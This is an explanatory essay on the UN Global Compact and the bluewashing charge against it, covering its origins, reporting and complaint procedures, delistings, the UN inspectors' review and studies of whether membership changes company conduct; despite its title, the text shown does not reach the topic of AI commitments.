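# The UN Global Compact, the charge of bluewashing, and what it suggests about voluntary AI commitments

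## What the Global Compact is and why critics call it bluewashing

The United Nations Global Compact is a voluntary programme in which companies pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report every year on their progress. It began in 2000 with about fifty companies. According to the UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook*, it now has more than 20,000 business participants and 3,800 others, such as foundations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), across 160 countries. Critics have attacked the programme since its launch for what they call bluewashing, in which a company uses its association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve its reputation without a matching change in conduct.

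### From Davos to the Ten Principles

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact to business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 31 January 1999. In the speech, which the United Nations published as *Secretary-General Proposes Global Compact on Human Rights, Labour, Environment* (1999), Annan argued that markets had spread faster than societies could adjust, leaving the global economy open to a backlash. Industrialised countries had responded to the Great Depression with social safety nets, and Annan wanted a comparable bargain on a world scale.

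Annan asked companies to adopt core values on human rights, labour standards and the environment. He said that business could make a real difference in these areas and that governments had already agreed on universal standards for them. He also feared that open trade would suffer if nothing was done, because interest groups were pressing to write social and environmental restrictions into trade agreements. He considered their concerns legitimate but thought trade restrictions were the wrong way to address them. In return for the companies' support, he offered practical help from UN agencies and, "more important, perhaps", UN backing for open markets. So from its first public mention, the Compact was partly an alternative to binding social and environmental rules in trade agreements.

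The Compact launched in New York on 26 July 2000. In a newspaper article that day, *A new coalition for universal values*, Annan (2000) listed what the companies had agreed to do. They would promote the Compact in their mission statements and annual reports, post examples of progress or lessons learned on a UN website at least once a year, and join the UN in partnership projects. The Compact began with nine principles, and Annan added a tenth, on corruption, in June 2004.

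| Area | What companies pledge | International text behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 1. Support and respect human rights. 2. Avoid complicity in abuses. | Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Labour | 3. Uphold freedom of association and collective bargaining. 4. Eliminate forced labour. 5. Abolish child labour. 6. Eliminate discrimination at work. | International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work |
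| Environment | 7. Take a precautionary approach. 8. Promote greater environmental responsibility. 9. Encourage environmentally friendly technologies. | Rio Declaration of 1992 |
| Anti-corruption | 10. Work against corruption, including extortion and bribery. | UN Convention against Corruption |

Some of these principles are fairly definite, since a company either employs children or doesn't. Others give only a direction. Principle 8, for example, sets no figure, so nobody can say how much pollution would break it.

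### How a company joins and what it gains

A company applies by filling in an online profile with its ownership, revenue and number of employees. Its chief executive then signs an automatically generated letter of commitment to the UN Secretary-General. The letter commits the company to implementing the Ten Principles, supporting the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and filing an annual report, the Communication on Progress. The company also pays a yearly fee that rises with its revenue. Companies of almost any size can apply, since the United Nations' page *UN Global Compact* lists only active operations and at least one direct employee as requirements.

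The Compact turns away four kinds of company:

- those under UN sanctions
- those on the UN's list of ineligible vendors for ethical reasons
- those that earn revenue from anti-personnel landmines or cluster bombs
- those that earn revenue from producing tobacco

Apart from the UN's own blacklists, the entry requirements don't cover an applicant's record on human rights, labour or the environment. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) points out in *What is the Global Compact*, a guide for people with complaints against businesses, that private military companies may join.

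A company that joins appears on the Compact's public list of participants and may request a "We Support" version of the logo. The logo, a blue globe inside a wreath, closely resembles the UN's own, as the Dutch research centre SOMO noted in *Global Compact Rejects Independent Panel’s Criticism*. Members also get training, contacts and access to UN agencies. FIDH adds that they can present themselves as acting on the Ten Principles without having to prove that they do.

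### How the reputational benefit arises

The word "bluewash" came from a San Francisco campaign group, the Transnational Resource and Action Center, now called CorpWatch. It plays on "greenwash", the older term for misleading environmental publicity. CorpWatch's *Tangled Up In Blue*, published two months after the Compact's launch, warned that companies would "bluewash" their image by wrapping themselves in the UN flag. In support, it cited guidelines in which officials at the UN's own development agency had written that in any joint publicity with a company "a mutual image transfer inevitably takes place".

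Shoppers and investors rarely know how a company treats the workers in a supplier's factory on another continent, so they look for signs. In *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, the political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2014) describe voluntary programmes as clubs that supply such signs. Only members may use the club's brand, which lets outsiders identify them and reward them with goodwill, customer loyalty, higher prices or lighter treatment by regulators. In exchange, members are supposed to pay for improvements that the law does not require.

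That exchange breaks down if the sign is easy for every company to give. A chief executive can write a letter just as easily at a company with forced labour in its supply chain as at one that has spent years getting rid of it, so buyers cannot use the letter to distinguish between them. The first company can gain the goodwill without the expensive work of removing forced labour, which Berliner and Prakash call shirking. It benefits as long as the goodwill is worth more than the likely losses from being found out.

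### The critics' charges

CorpWatch mainly objected that members gained UN standing without any proof of conduct. It wrote that companies could "declare their allegiance to UN principles without making a commitment to follow them". The early participants included Nike, Shell and Rio Tinto, which had all been targets of human rights or environmental campaigns. Nine days before the launch, the UN had issued guidelines that made businesses complicit in human rights abuses "not eligible for partnership". But UN officials also said they had no capacity to monitor companies, and CorpWatch asked how they could then know whom to exclude.

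The Alliance for a Corporate-Free UN, a network of campaign groups that included CorpWatch's allies in Asia, Latin America and Europe, made the same criticism. In EarthRights International's December 2002 fact sheet, *The Alliance for a Corporate-Free UN*, the network noted that a company joined the Compact by sending a letter of support and one example of good practice. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the main international business lobby, had asked for the same two things in its own 1991 charter, and the Alliance saw little sign that such anecdotes had changed how companies operated.

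Friendlier organisations had similar doubts. Pierre Sané, then head of Amnesty International, appeared at the launch and asked for independent monitoring, publication of the results and sanctions for violators. Seven years later his successor, Irene Khan, told a Compact summit that the programme had begun to remove companies, but "largely on technical and procedural grounds", according to the extract in *Irene Khan on the Global Compact* (2007). According to its own handbook, the Compact has no mandate to be "a compliance or monitoring body". The two sides largely agree on these facts but dispute whether a listing and a logo still amount to an endorsement.

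Critics also argued that business had shaped the Compact's design. The fullest account is *High Time for UN to Break 'Partnership' with the ICC* (2001) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying. Twenty-five executives from an ICC delegation met Annan and other senior UN officials in February 1998, almost a year before the Davos speech, and the two sides promised to work together more closely. The ICC was the first group to join the Compact, in March 1999, and it had a Global Compact website months before the UN did. On the day of the launch, its secretary-general, Maria Livanos Cattaui, wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* that business "would look askance" at any proposal for outsiders to assess companies' performance.

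The ICC wanted a Compact without outside assessment and got one, but it is harder to establish whether its lobbying produced that result. UN officials said they lacked the mandate and the staff to police companies, which would have led them to the same design. Annan had political reasons too. CorpWatch itself suspected that he was courting business partly in the hope that American companies would press Congress to pay the country's overdue UN dues.

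The most far-reaching charge is that voluntary pledges displace binding rules. This was the theme of a counter-event in Geneva on 4 July 2007, the day before the Compact's second summit. Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace wrote in his speaking notes, collected in Global Policy Forum Europe's *Whose Partnership for whose development* (2007), that "It is not the business of the United Nations to organize business roundtables." Mittler argued that the UN's job was to set binding standards and see that governments could enforce them. The development charity ActionAid also wanted legally binding rules. Amnesty's representative, Audrey Gaughran, was milder, crediting the Compact with an important role in corporate learning and calling voluntary initiatives "one part of the larger puzzle", as quoted in the organisers' press release, the Berne Declaration's *NGOs Criticize “Blue Washing” by the Global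 Compact* (2007).

Two episodes give the displacement charge some support. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the ICC withdrew in March 2000 from a UN review of how well voluntary initiatives worked, and that in its withdrawal letter it named the Compact as an example of where its resources could do more good. The second episode concerns the UN Norms, draft human rights duties for companies that a UN expert body approved in 2003. Melik Özden of CETIM, a Geneva research and advocacy centre, told the 2007 hearing that the ICC and the International Organisation of Employers had fought the draft throughout, partly by arguing that the Compact was quite sufficient. The UN Commission on Human Rights did not adopt the draft. In 2005 it asked instead for a special representative on business and human rights, and Annan chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor who had helped create the Compact.

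This is good evidence that business lobbies used the Compact as an argument against law, but much weaker evidence that law would have come without the Compact. Another speaker at the hearing, Vicente Paolo Yu of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, recalled that the UN had tried to write a code of conduct for multinationals from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. That attempt failed years before the Compact was proposed. Many governments on the commission also had their own objections to the Norms, including that they had never asked for them.

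### The defence: a learning forum

Ruggie thought the critics were faulting the Compact for failing to be something it had never tried to be. In a 2002 article that Berliner and Prakash quote, he granted that it was not a legally binding code with performance criteria and independent monitoring. He wrote that "its core is a learning forum", to which companies would submit case studies of what they had done to put the principles into practice. The UN, unions, NGOs and other companies would discuss them and work towards a shared view of good practice, and the results would go into a public database. Ruggie hoped that good practices would then drive out bad ones through "dialogue, transparency, advocacy and competition".

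Georg Kell, the Compact's executive director, defended the easy entry on the same grounds. He told Thalif Deen (2010), in *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*, that the programme had kept its entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. The Compact, he said, was "neither a seal of approval, nor a certification". He also argued that membership makes bad behaviour riskier, because a public commitment gives critics something to hold against a company, and a phone picture from a factory in one country can become a headline in another.

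The case for low entry requirements is reasonable, because a programme that admitted only companies with clean records would include few that needed to learn from it. But a learning forum does not have to give its members a logo that resembles the UN's, and the logo is a large part of what critics object to. Kell's point about exposure also depends on outside scrutiny. Journalists and campaigners watch Nike and Shell closely, but are unlikely to give most of the Compact's 20,000 participants the same attention.

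The dispute over the Compact reflects a disagreement about why companies break their pledges. Case studies and the example of peers are a sensible remedy if companies do so mainly from ignorance, or because nobody around them takes the principles seriously. But if the reason is that compliance is expensive, more discussion will not help much, and somebody has to check whether companies are keeping their pledges.

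### The Compact's support for binding law

Neither Annan nor Kell presented the Compact as a replacement for government. In his launch-day article, Annan called the role of the state "indispensable" and argued only that the world could not wait for governments to do everything. The Compact's more recent statements go further and are directly relevant to the displacement charge.

Mandatory due diligence laws oblige a company to look for human rights and environmental harm in its operations and supply chains and to act on what it finds. In February 2024, before an expected vote on a European Union directive of this kind, the UN Global Compact (2024) endorsed such laws and noted "the limitations of voluntary due diligence measures in failing to hold companies accountable". Its critics had been saying something close to this for two decades. A year later, as the EU began simplifying its rules,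 the UN Global Compact encouraged "upholding current corporate sustainability laws".

It repeated its support in late 2025, ahead of the final negotiations on the EU's changes. The exact date is uncertain because the copy of its statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website carries both 17 October and 17 November. The statement's central phrase is "a smart mix of both voluntary and mandatory measures", and the UN Global Compact wants the mandatory measures to be "anchored and aligned with international standards". It also pointed to a joint appeal from August 2025, in which more than 480 organisations, over 200 of them businesses and investors, asked the EU to preserve the core of its due diligence rules.

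The Compact now lobbies for binding law, so the charge that it uses its voluntary scheme as a reason to have none does not describe its present policy. The charge does describe how the ICC used the Compact in the scheme's first years, when the UN Norms were still under consideration. The 2025 statement does not specify penalties, a right for victims to sue or which companies a law should cover, and those details determine how much a due diligence law requires. It supports regional legislation that the EU had already drafted, whereas the campaigners of 2007 wanted binding standards from the UN itself. It also does not commit the companies on the Compact's list to anything, and the handbook does not require companies to support such laws or show that they comply with them in order to join.

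## How companies report, how complaints are handled and who is removed

The Compact has removed thousands of companies that stopped filing their annual Communication on Progress (CoP). It also has a procedure for complaints that a member has seriously abused the Ten Principles, but this has far less effect on who remains a member.

### The annual report

For the CoP, the chief executive signs a standard statement of continued support, and the company either answers an online questionnaire or uploads its own sustainability report. The March 2024 version of the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* gives companies from 1 April to 31 July each year to submit both.

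If a company files nothing in 2026, its public status changes to "non-communicating" on 1 August, according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026). It can restore its active status by filing a late report before the end of December. Otherwise, the Compact delists it on 1 January 2027. To rejoin, it must send a completed questionnaire or a sustainability report with its application. Under the Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2024), the Compact does not publish that document, so outsiders cannot see what the company did to rejoin.

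New members get more time because their first report isn't due until the year after they join. A company that joined in January 2026 and never filed a report would stay on the list until January 2028. Companies that join in the second half of a year may keep their first report private.

Few companies reported in the Compact's early years. *United Nations corporate partnerships* (Fall and Zahran, 2010), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), put the share at 35 per cent in 2002. The Compact then introduced a series of warnings, according to CSRwire, a corporate responsibility news service. A company that missed one deadline became "non-communicating", and one that missed two in a row became "inactive". The Compact removed it after another year of inactivity, so about three years could pass between a company's last report and its removal. Under the present rules, a company has five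 months after a missed deadline before the Compact removes it.

The Compact first removed companies from its list in January 2008, when it dropped 394 at once. About 76 per cent of participants reported that year. The threat of removal probably contributed to the increase in reporting, but it may not explain all of it, because the Compact had also been tightening its guidance and offering training.

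### Who checks the answers

The questionnaire covers governance, human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It involves "no scoring or ranking", according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire*. The software blocks submission if a mandatory question is unanswered, and it requires the percentages describing the company's board to add up to 100. But when a question asks for a figure, the company has to give one only if it marks the answer as "Known". The finished report appears on the company's public profile within a few minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to read it first.

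Companies that upload a sustainability report provide even less standard information. They face no penalty for choosing this option, and their profiles show "Submitted" either way, according to the UN Global Compact help page *What are the disadvantages of uploading the Sustainability Report*. The Compact's Italian network expects the questionnaire to become the only option in time (Global Compact Network, *Communication on Progress*).

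The Compact does not verify what companies report. It calls the CoP its "accountability mechanism" on its web page *The Communication on Progress*, but it also disclaims any responsibility there for the accuracy of the data. The form that companies fill in has a similar notice. In the copy that the food company Real Outdoor Food (2025) filed, the question about projects the company is proud of has a warning that the answers "have not been independently verified by the UN Global Compact".

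The Compact relies on outsiders to read the reports and object to what they find. In January 2009, for example, a coalition of 38 investors worth more than $3 trillion wrote to the heads of 130 listed members about their reports and praised 25 of them for notably good ones, according to the UN Global Compact (2009). But the 130 were fewer than 3 per cent of the Compact's roughly 5,000 business participants at the time. Investors can also judge how thorough a report is by reading it, but they can't tell whether it describes the company's factories correctly.

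### How the Compact handles a complaint

Anyone may write to the Compact alleging that a member has committed "systematic or egregious abuse" of its principles. Under the 2024 Integrity Measures, the complaint then goes through these steps:

1. Staff set aside complaints that are frivolous on their face.
2. They ask the company to send written comments to the complainant, with a copy to the Compact, and to keep the Compact informed of anything it does about the problem.
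3. They may try to mediate, bring in a local network, a UN agency or the Compact's Board, or tell the parties about complaint procedures elsewhere, such as the one under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies.
4. As a last resort, and after consulting the Board, they may delist the company. This requires either an admission by an authorised company representative or a finding of guilt by "a competent court or other body".

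A company that refuses to enter into dialogue within two months may be labelled "non-communicating", in which case it also loses the right to use the Compact's name and logo. The label is removed as soon as a dialogue begins. There is no deadline for finishing the dialogue, so a company can meet the requirement by answering letters without changing anything.

The Compact also says that "no entity involved in the process should make any public statements" until the parties resolve the matter, or there is an admission or a finding of guilt. Confidentiality can make it easier for a company to discuss its faults, and it protects companies from accusations that turn out to be wrong. But publicity is usually a campaign group's only means of pressure, and the Compact asks the group to give it up with no time limit.

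The requirement for an admission or an official finding is easier to defend. The Compact has no investigators, and it would be unfair to expel a company based only on an accusation. But the worst abuses often take place where courts are weak or the government is involved, so a finding of guilt may never come.

However, the Compact does not need a court ruling to remove a company. After reviewing the complaint and the company's responses, it may remove any company whose continued listing it considers "detrimental to the reputation and integrity of the Global Compact". So when an accused company stays on the list, the lack of a verdict does not fully explain why, because the Compact could have removed it and chose not to.

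### The PetroChina complaint

PetroChina, the publicly traded arm of the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), joined the Compact in August 2007. CNPC was the Sudanese government's largest oil partner during the war in Darfur. On 15 December 2008 the campaign group Investors Against Genocide and the research centre SOMO filed a formal complaint accusing PetroChina of failing to respect human rights, largely because of its relationship with CNPC. They asked the Compact to remove PetroChina if the matter was not satisfactorily resolved within three months, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Global Compact complaint against PetroChina*.

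The complainants had already met the Compact's staff twice to discuss a draft. Global Compact Critics, a network that SOMO funded, gave their side in *NGOs to Further Challenge UN Global Compact to Uphold Its "Integrity Measures"* (2009). By that account, the Compact emailed them on the day they filed the complaint to ask them to withdraw it. They refused, and on 7 January 2009 more than 80 organisations published a letter supporting them.

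Georg Kell, the Compact's executive director, rejected the complaint five days later. Kell (2009), in *UN Global Compact Office Responds to NGO Letter*, argued that the same concerns applied to many companies in conflict zones, and that the campaigners had singled out PetroChina largely because it had joined. He said delisting would deny the company "the opportunity to learn". He preferred to work through a new local network in Sudan, and objected to campaigners using the Compact "as a vehicle for targeting individual companies". That objection is hard to reconcile with his 2010 argument that critics can hold members to their public commitment, which is what the PetroChina campaigners were doing.

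Mark Moody-Stuart, vice chair of the Compact's Board, gave a different reason. PetroChina itself did not operate in Sudan, and CNPC, which did, had not joined the Compact. In *Sir Mark Moody-Stuart replies to NGO letter to UN Global Compact* (2009), he conceded that this "may seem a somewhat legalistic point" but thought it difficult to hold a subsidiary responsible for its majority shareholder. The Board agreed in July 2009 that the matter needed no further action. It also decided that operating in a repressive country could not be the sole ground for removing a company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of meeting of the Global Compact Board*.

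Moody-Stuart had a point about control, since a subsidiary cannot give orders to its parent. But his reasoning also lets a corporate group enrol its listed subsidiary in the Compact while the controversial work is done by a parent that has promised nothing. The complainants had not asked for immediate expulsion, and the procedure would have begun with a request for PetroChina's written comments. The Compact forwarded the letters to both companies and passed on a reply from CNPC, but because it had declined to treat the case as an integrity matter, neither company faced a deadline or a change of status.

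PetroChina still described itself as a member of the Compact in a March 2021 report. The Compact has since delisted the company, and gives the reason as "Non-responsive" in its profile *PetroChina Company Limited*.

### The Ayoreo complaint

The PetroChina dispute was partly about whether the member itself had done anything. There was much less doubt about this with Yaguarete Porá, a Brazilian-owned ranching company in Paraguay that joined in January 2008. It owned 78,549 hectares of the ancestral land of the Ayoreo-Totobiegosode, some of whom live in the forest without contact with outsiders. The company planned to keep 16,784 hectares, about a fifth, as continuous forest, according to *Ban Ki-moon urged to remove Brazilian ranchers from UN 'Global Compact'* (2010) by Survival International, a campaign group for indigenous peoples.

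In October 2008, Paraguay's government watchdog concluded after an investigation that Yaguarete Porá had "violated the fundamental rights of indigenous people" (Survival, *Company destroying uncontacted tribe's land is condemned*, 2008). The authorities later charged and fined the company for clearing forest illegally and concealing evidence that uncontacted Ayoreo lived there. *UN fails Paraguay's Ayoreo Indians* (Sounds and Colours, 2011) reported that the company meanwhile advertised its Compact membership on its website.

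Ayoreo leaders wrote to the Compact in 2011 to ask it to expel the company. The Compact replied that it had "neither the resources nor the mandate to conduct investigations into any of our participants", according to Survival International's *UN fails uncontacted Indians* (2011). But Paraguay had already investigated. The Compact's current rules accept a finding of guilt by a court "or other body", and the watchdog's conclusion and the fine seem close to meeting that standard. The Compact could at least have considered whether the case was damaging its reputation.

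Yaguarete Porá kept filing reports, the last in May 2022. The Compact eventually delisted it, and its profile, UN Global Compact's *Yaguarete Pora Sociedad Anonima*, lists the reason as "Merger or acquisition".

### What the delisting figures count

The Compact often cites the number of companies it has removed as evidence that it takes its rules seriously. The number is large, but its definition has changed. The count of 1,005 comes from Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*, and the three latest totals come from successive versions of the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants*.

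| Date | Total delisted | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2009 | 1,005 | Companies, for missed reports |
| March 2011 | More than 2,000 | Companies, under the reporting rules |
| About August 2024 | 16,095 | Companies and other bodies, for missed reports |
| May 2025 | 19,165 | Companies and other bodies, for any reason |
| June 2026 | 20,666 | Companies and other bodies, for any reason |

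Only the last two totals are directly comparable, and they differ by about 1,500. Part of the jump between 2024 and 2025 may come from the wider definition. The recent lists also include bodies that were never businesses, such as the municipality of Encarnación in Paraguay. Global Compact Network Singapore has also been delisted.

A missed report is weak evidence of misconduct. According to CSRwire, the Compact has acknowledged that a company that doesn't report may still be following the principles. Small companies find reporting harder because they have fewer staff, and the JIU noted that the Compact offered them little specific guidance. The figures also don't capture misconduct, since a company can damage the environment or mistreat its workers and stay on the list by filing on time. Yaguarete Porá stayed on the list this way for more than a decade after the watchdog's finding.

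### Whether a bad status hurts a company

There is some evidence that missing a report is costly for listed companies. In *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, Estefania Amer used an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return that investors would normally have expected. When companies became "non-communicating", their shares fell by an average of 1.6 per cent relative to that expectation over five trading days. For a company worth $10 billion, this would be a loss of $160 million, far more than the cost of reporting.

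The event in Amer's study is the first warning, though, not expulsion. The study also provides no direct evidence about the many delisted members without traded shares. Investors may have taken the missing report as a sign of poor management, without caring much about the Compact.

Investors also react to misconduct itself, but the effect lasts longer for some kinds than for others. Borisova and Rockinger (2016), in *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles*, found that share prices fell significantly on the day that news of irresponsible behaviour came out. The loss lasted when the news concerned pollution, complicity or bribery, which tend to have legal and economic consequences. They found no pronounced lasting effect for child labour, forced labour or violations of freedom of association. Listed companies therefore have a market incentive to file their reports, but a weaker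 one to fix some of the labour problems that the reports are supposed to cover.

### The UN inspectors' review

The most thorough official examination of these rules is the review by the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the UN system's independent external inspection body. Its inspectors studied the Compact from May 2009 to April 2010. They read its documents, interviewed more than 50 UN officials and participants, and surveyed 90 local networks, of which 43 per cent replied. They also planned to survey the members, but the Compact declined to provide contact details, citing confidentiality and "client survey fatigue". It gave them the results of its own survey instead, so the review has no independent survey of members' views.

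The Compact told the inspectors that it had received 73 complaints and had handled 29 through its dialogue procedure. It said that some complainants had not wanted to go further and that other matters were unsuitable. The inspectors could not get a breakdown showing what the complaints alleged, how many the parties had resolved or how many companies were removed, so outsiders cannot judge whether 29 was a reasonable number.

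Fall and Zahran also compared a random sample of 58 CoPs with the Compact's reporting guide. Two thirds met all the requirements. Companies did best on the environment and worst on freedom of association, child labour and forced labour. Some reports that the Compact's website showed as meeting every requirement were unsatisfactory, and some that it showed as falling short were satisfactory. The review does not give the number of these errors, so it is unclear how unreliable the labels were. The inspectors checked the reports only against the guide and did not visit companies to see whether the contents were true.

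The inspectors' main proposal was that the UN General Assembly should require the Compact to screen applicants against criteria set in advance. The Compact already looked applicants up in a commercial database and consulted its local networks, but the inspectors could not work out what would lead it to refuse an applicant, even after interviewing its officials. They pointed to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which had an outside firm check about 100 potential partners a year for matters such as litigation and child labour. Only a third of the local networks that replied wanted stricter selection, although 46 per cent wanted the Compact to apply its Integrity Measures more vigorously to complaints.

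In a statement of 24 March 2011, the UN Global Compact (2011) called the review "deeply flawed and inaccurate" and complained that the JIU had ignored corrections the Compact had sent twice. Its two most specific objections were that the inspectors had overlooked the Compact's surveys of thousands of businesses and had failed to acknowledge its expulsion of more than 2,000 companies.

Neither objection answers the review's main criticism. The surveys recorded what companies reported about themselves, and the Compact had refused the access needed for an independent survey. The Compact expelled companies for breaking its reporting rules, which the inspectors had already noted. Campaigners were pleased with the review. Andreas Missbach of the Berne Declaration, a Swiss campaign group, told the news agency IPS that it confirmed "what civil society has been saying since the beginning" (carried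 by Common Dreams, 2011).

Ban Ki-moon, who chaired the Compact's Board as UN Secretary-General, responded much more favourably seven months later. In comments published in October (United Nations, 2011), he called the review "an important study that should be welcomed" and said that the Compact had already carried out many of its recommendations or was doing so. He left the decision on entry criteria to the General Assembly, but warned that too high a barrier might keep out companies with much to contribute. He added that the existing checks had led the Compact to turn some applicants away.

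Ban pointed out that the Board received a report on the Integrity Measures before every meeting. That gives the Board more information about how staff apply the rules but does not test whether companies' reports are accurate.

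## Whether membership changes what companies do

The Compact does not verify its members' reports, so researchers have used analysts' ratings, records of misconduct and companies' replies to allegations to study members' conduct. They have found that large listed companies adopt more policies after joining, but have not found that these companies pollute less or treat workers better. The results for privately held companies are more encouraging.

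### Two rival predictions

The Compact's defenders expect members to improve through regular contact with one another, a position Berliner and Prakash call the norm-based view. They think this should work without inspections or penalties, because managers who come to see child labour checks as a normal part of the job will carry them out anyway.

The incentive-based view is that members will shirk unless someone checks on them and punishes failures. Even a company that is shirking may adopt a written human rights policy, because it costs little and gives the company something to put in its annual report. Berliner and Prakash call this "strategic shirking".

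Both views therefore predict more policies and programmes. The two views differ over pollution and labour abuses, which are expensive to fix, so a useful test has to measure cheap and expensive improvements separately.

### Forty-two American members

Berliner and Prakash ran such a test on 2,950 listed American companies between 2000 and 2010, using 21,738 observations that each covered one company in one year. Only 42 companies had joined the Compact by the end of 2009. The United States had an active local network, so if contact with other members improves conduct, there was a fair chance of seeing the effect there.

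The measures of conduct came from the KLD ratings, which score companies on social and environmental performance. Analysts gave each company a one or a zero for each item on two lists, "strengths" and "concerns". The strengths included recycling, pollution prevention programmes and human rights policies. The concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions, trouble with regulators and major recent controversies over labour standards in the supply chain.

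Berliner and Prakash treated the strengths as easy to earn, because a company could get them with a programme that achieved little. The concerns were harder to remove, since they involved a company's main business. Earlier research by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel supports this distinction for the environmental ratings. They found that companies with more concerns had worse records on pollution and regulatory compliance, while the strengths had no such connection with performance.

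Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because the companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the rest. Berliner and Prakash therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies average 2 concerns before joining and 3 afterwards, while other companies go from 1 to 1.4 over the same years. Members end up with 1.6 more concerns than non-members, but 1 of that gap existed before they joined. Members' concerns rose by 1 and non-members' by 0.4, so the estimated effect of membership is the difference, 0.6. This assumes that members' concerns would also have risen by 0.4 if they had not joined.

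Members' concerns rose relative to those of non-members, when they would have fallen if the Compact worked as intended. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between companies. All six effects are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Members compared with | Effect on strengths | Effect on concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members in the sample | +1.452 | +0.713 |
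| Non-members of similar size and profits | +0.958 | +0.492 |
| Non-members of similar size and profits in the same sector | +0.888 | +0.363 |

These differences are smaller than they look in standard deviations, because most companies had no strengths or concerns and the scores therefore varied little. Membership was associated with about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns per company. The rise in concerns was larger for human rights (1.023 standard deviations) than for the environment (0.463).

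Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were shirking. Members adopted more cheap policies but did not improve their conduct where doing so was costly, which fits the incentive-based view. But that view doesn't obviously explain why members' concerns rose faster than other companies', since a company that ignores its pledge should carry on as before.

### Why members' concerns may have risen

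Companies may have joined because trouble was already growing. Berliner and Prakash themselves took the large number of concerns before joining as a sign that companies join to repair their reputations. A company facing a new campaign over its suppliers might join the Compact and then accumulate more concerns as the campaign continues, which the method would wrongly count as an effect of membership.

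The matched comparisons in the table deal with part of this problem. They compare each member with five similar companies that never joined, and the estimated rise in concerns shrinks by a third to a half. However, Berliner and Prakash matched companies on sales, profits and sector, but not on earlier concerns, so a member in the middle of a scandal could have been matched with five companies that had none.

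Berliner and Prakash also tried instrumental variables, a technique that uses something that affects whether a company joins but has no separate effect on its conduct. They used membership among other companies in the same industry, in the United States and seven other countries, reasoning that companies copy their peers. The estimated rise in concerns was 3.53 standard deviations, about five times the main estimate, which is hard to believe. They saw no plausible way for other companies' membership to affect a company's conduct directly, and their statistical checks found no problem. But a scandal that hits a whole industry could push many of its companies to join and also add to their concerns.

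Members might also attract more scrutiny. A score of zero can mean that a company has a clean record or that nobody looked closely, so Berliner and Prakash estimated a model to try to separate the two. The results suggested that members' strengths got more attention than other companies' did, but that their concerns did not. Members still had more concerns after this adjustment, though the result was significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level. The model had to leave out the controls for each company, so it cannot show whether a company got more scrutiny after it joined.

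Such an increase is plausible. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), in *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer Signal*, argue that joining can attract attention from people who want to know whether a company is sincere about what it has signed. Some of the extra concerns may therefore be old problems that outsiders had only just noticed. Kayser and colleagues also mention that non-members may learn from the information a programme publishes. If non-members improve too, studies that compare members with them will understate the programme's benefits.

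Data on forty-two large American companies also provide little evidence about small members or those in other countries, as Berliner and Prakash acknowledge. Large American companies are an important group because they play a leading part in global supply chains, but most of the Compact's members are quite different.

These doubts seriously weaken the claim that membership makes conduct worse, but they do less to support the claim that it improves conduct, because concerns did not fall in any of the many versions of the model that Berliner and Prakash tried.

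### More favourable findings

Some earlier studies were more favourable to the Compact. Bernhagen and Mitchell compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to Berliner and Prakash's summary, members were more likely to have human rights policies and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz studied the 20 largest car makers and utilities and found that members were more likely to use a recognised standard for their sustainability reports. But Hamann and colleagues found no effect of membership on human rights checks among the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange.

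The favourable results mostly concern policies and reports, which both theories expect to improve. None of these studies dealt with the possibility that more responsible companies were more likely to join. Kayser and colleagues found some evidence of this. Companies were more likely to sign up if they already had the capacity to report, or if their disclosures were not misleading.

Sethi and Schepers reached the harshest academic verdict on the Compact. They examined its governance, funding and reporting procedures and concluded that it had "failed to induce its signatory companies to enhance their efforts". Their analysis helps explain why members might shirk, but it does not measure whether they did.

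Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, argues that both sides have used poor tests. Writing a policy is too easy to prove much, while conditions across thousands of suppliers' factories are too hard for even a committed company to change quickly. Thrall tested something of intermediate difficulty, whether companies reply publicly to accusations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an NGO, looks for allegations that a company has not answered, asks the company for a response and publishes the result. A company that replies draws attention to an accusation it could have left obscure.

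Thrall found that, among the world's largest listed companies, members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members, with a margin of error from 5.2 to 24.0. That was the most cautious of several estimates. An earlier draft, *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responsiveness* (Thrall 2020), checks whether members simply faced easier accusations by comparing companies named in the same complaint. When the campaign group Global Witness accused 26 companies, for example, six of the eight Compact members replied, against seven of the 18 others. Members had the higher response rate in seven of the ten largest such complaints.

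There is less evidence that joining changed a company's behaviour. Only 39 of the 420 companies in the draft had received requests both as members and as non-members. One was the Danish shipping company Maersk, which did not answer a request in 2007 and joined the Compact in 2009. In 2010 it replied to an allegation that a contractor's workers had attacked dockworkers in Mumbai. The reply mentioned its Compact membership, although this had little to do with the allegation.

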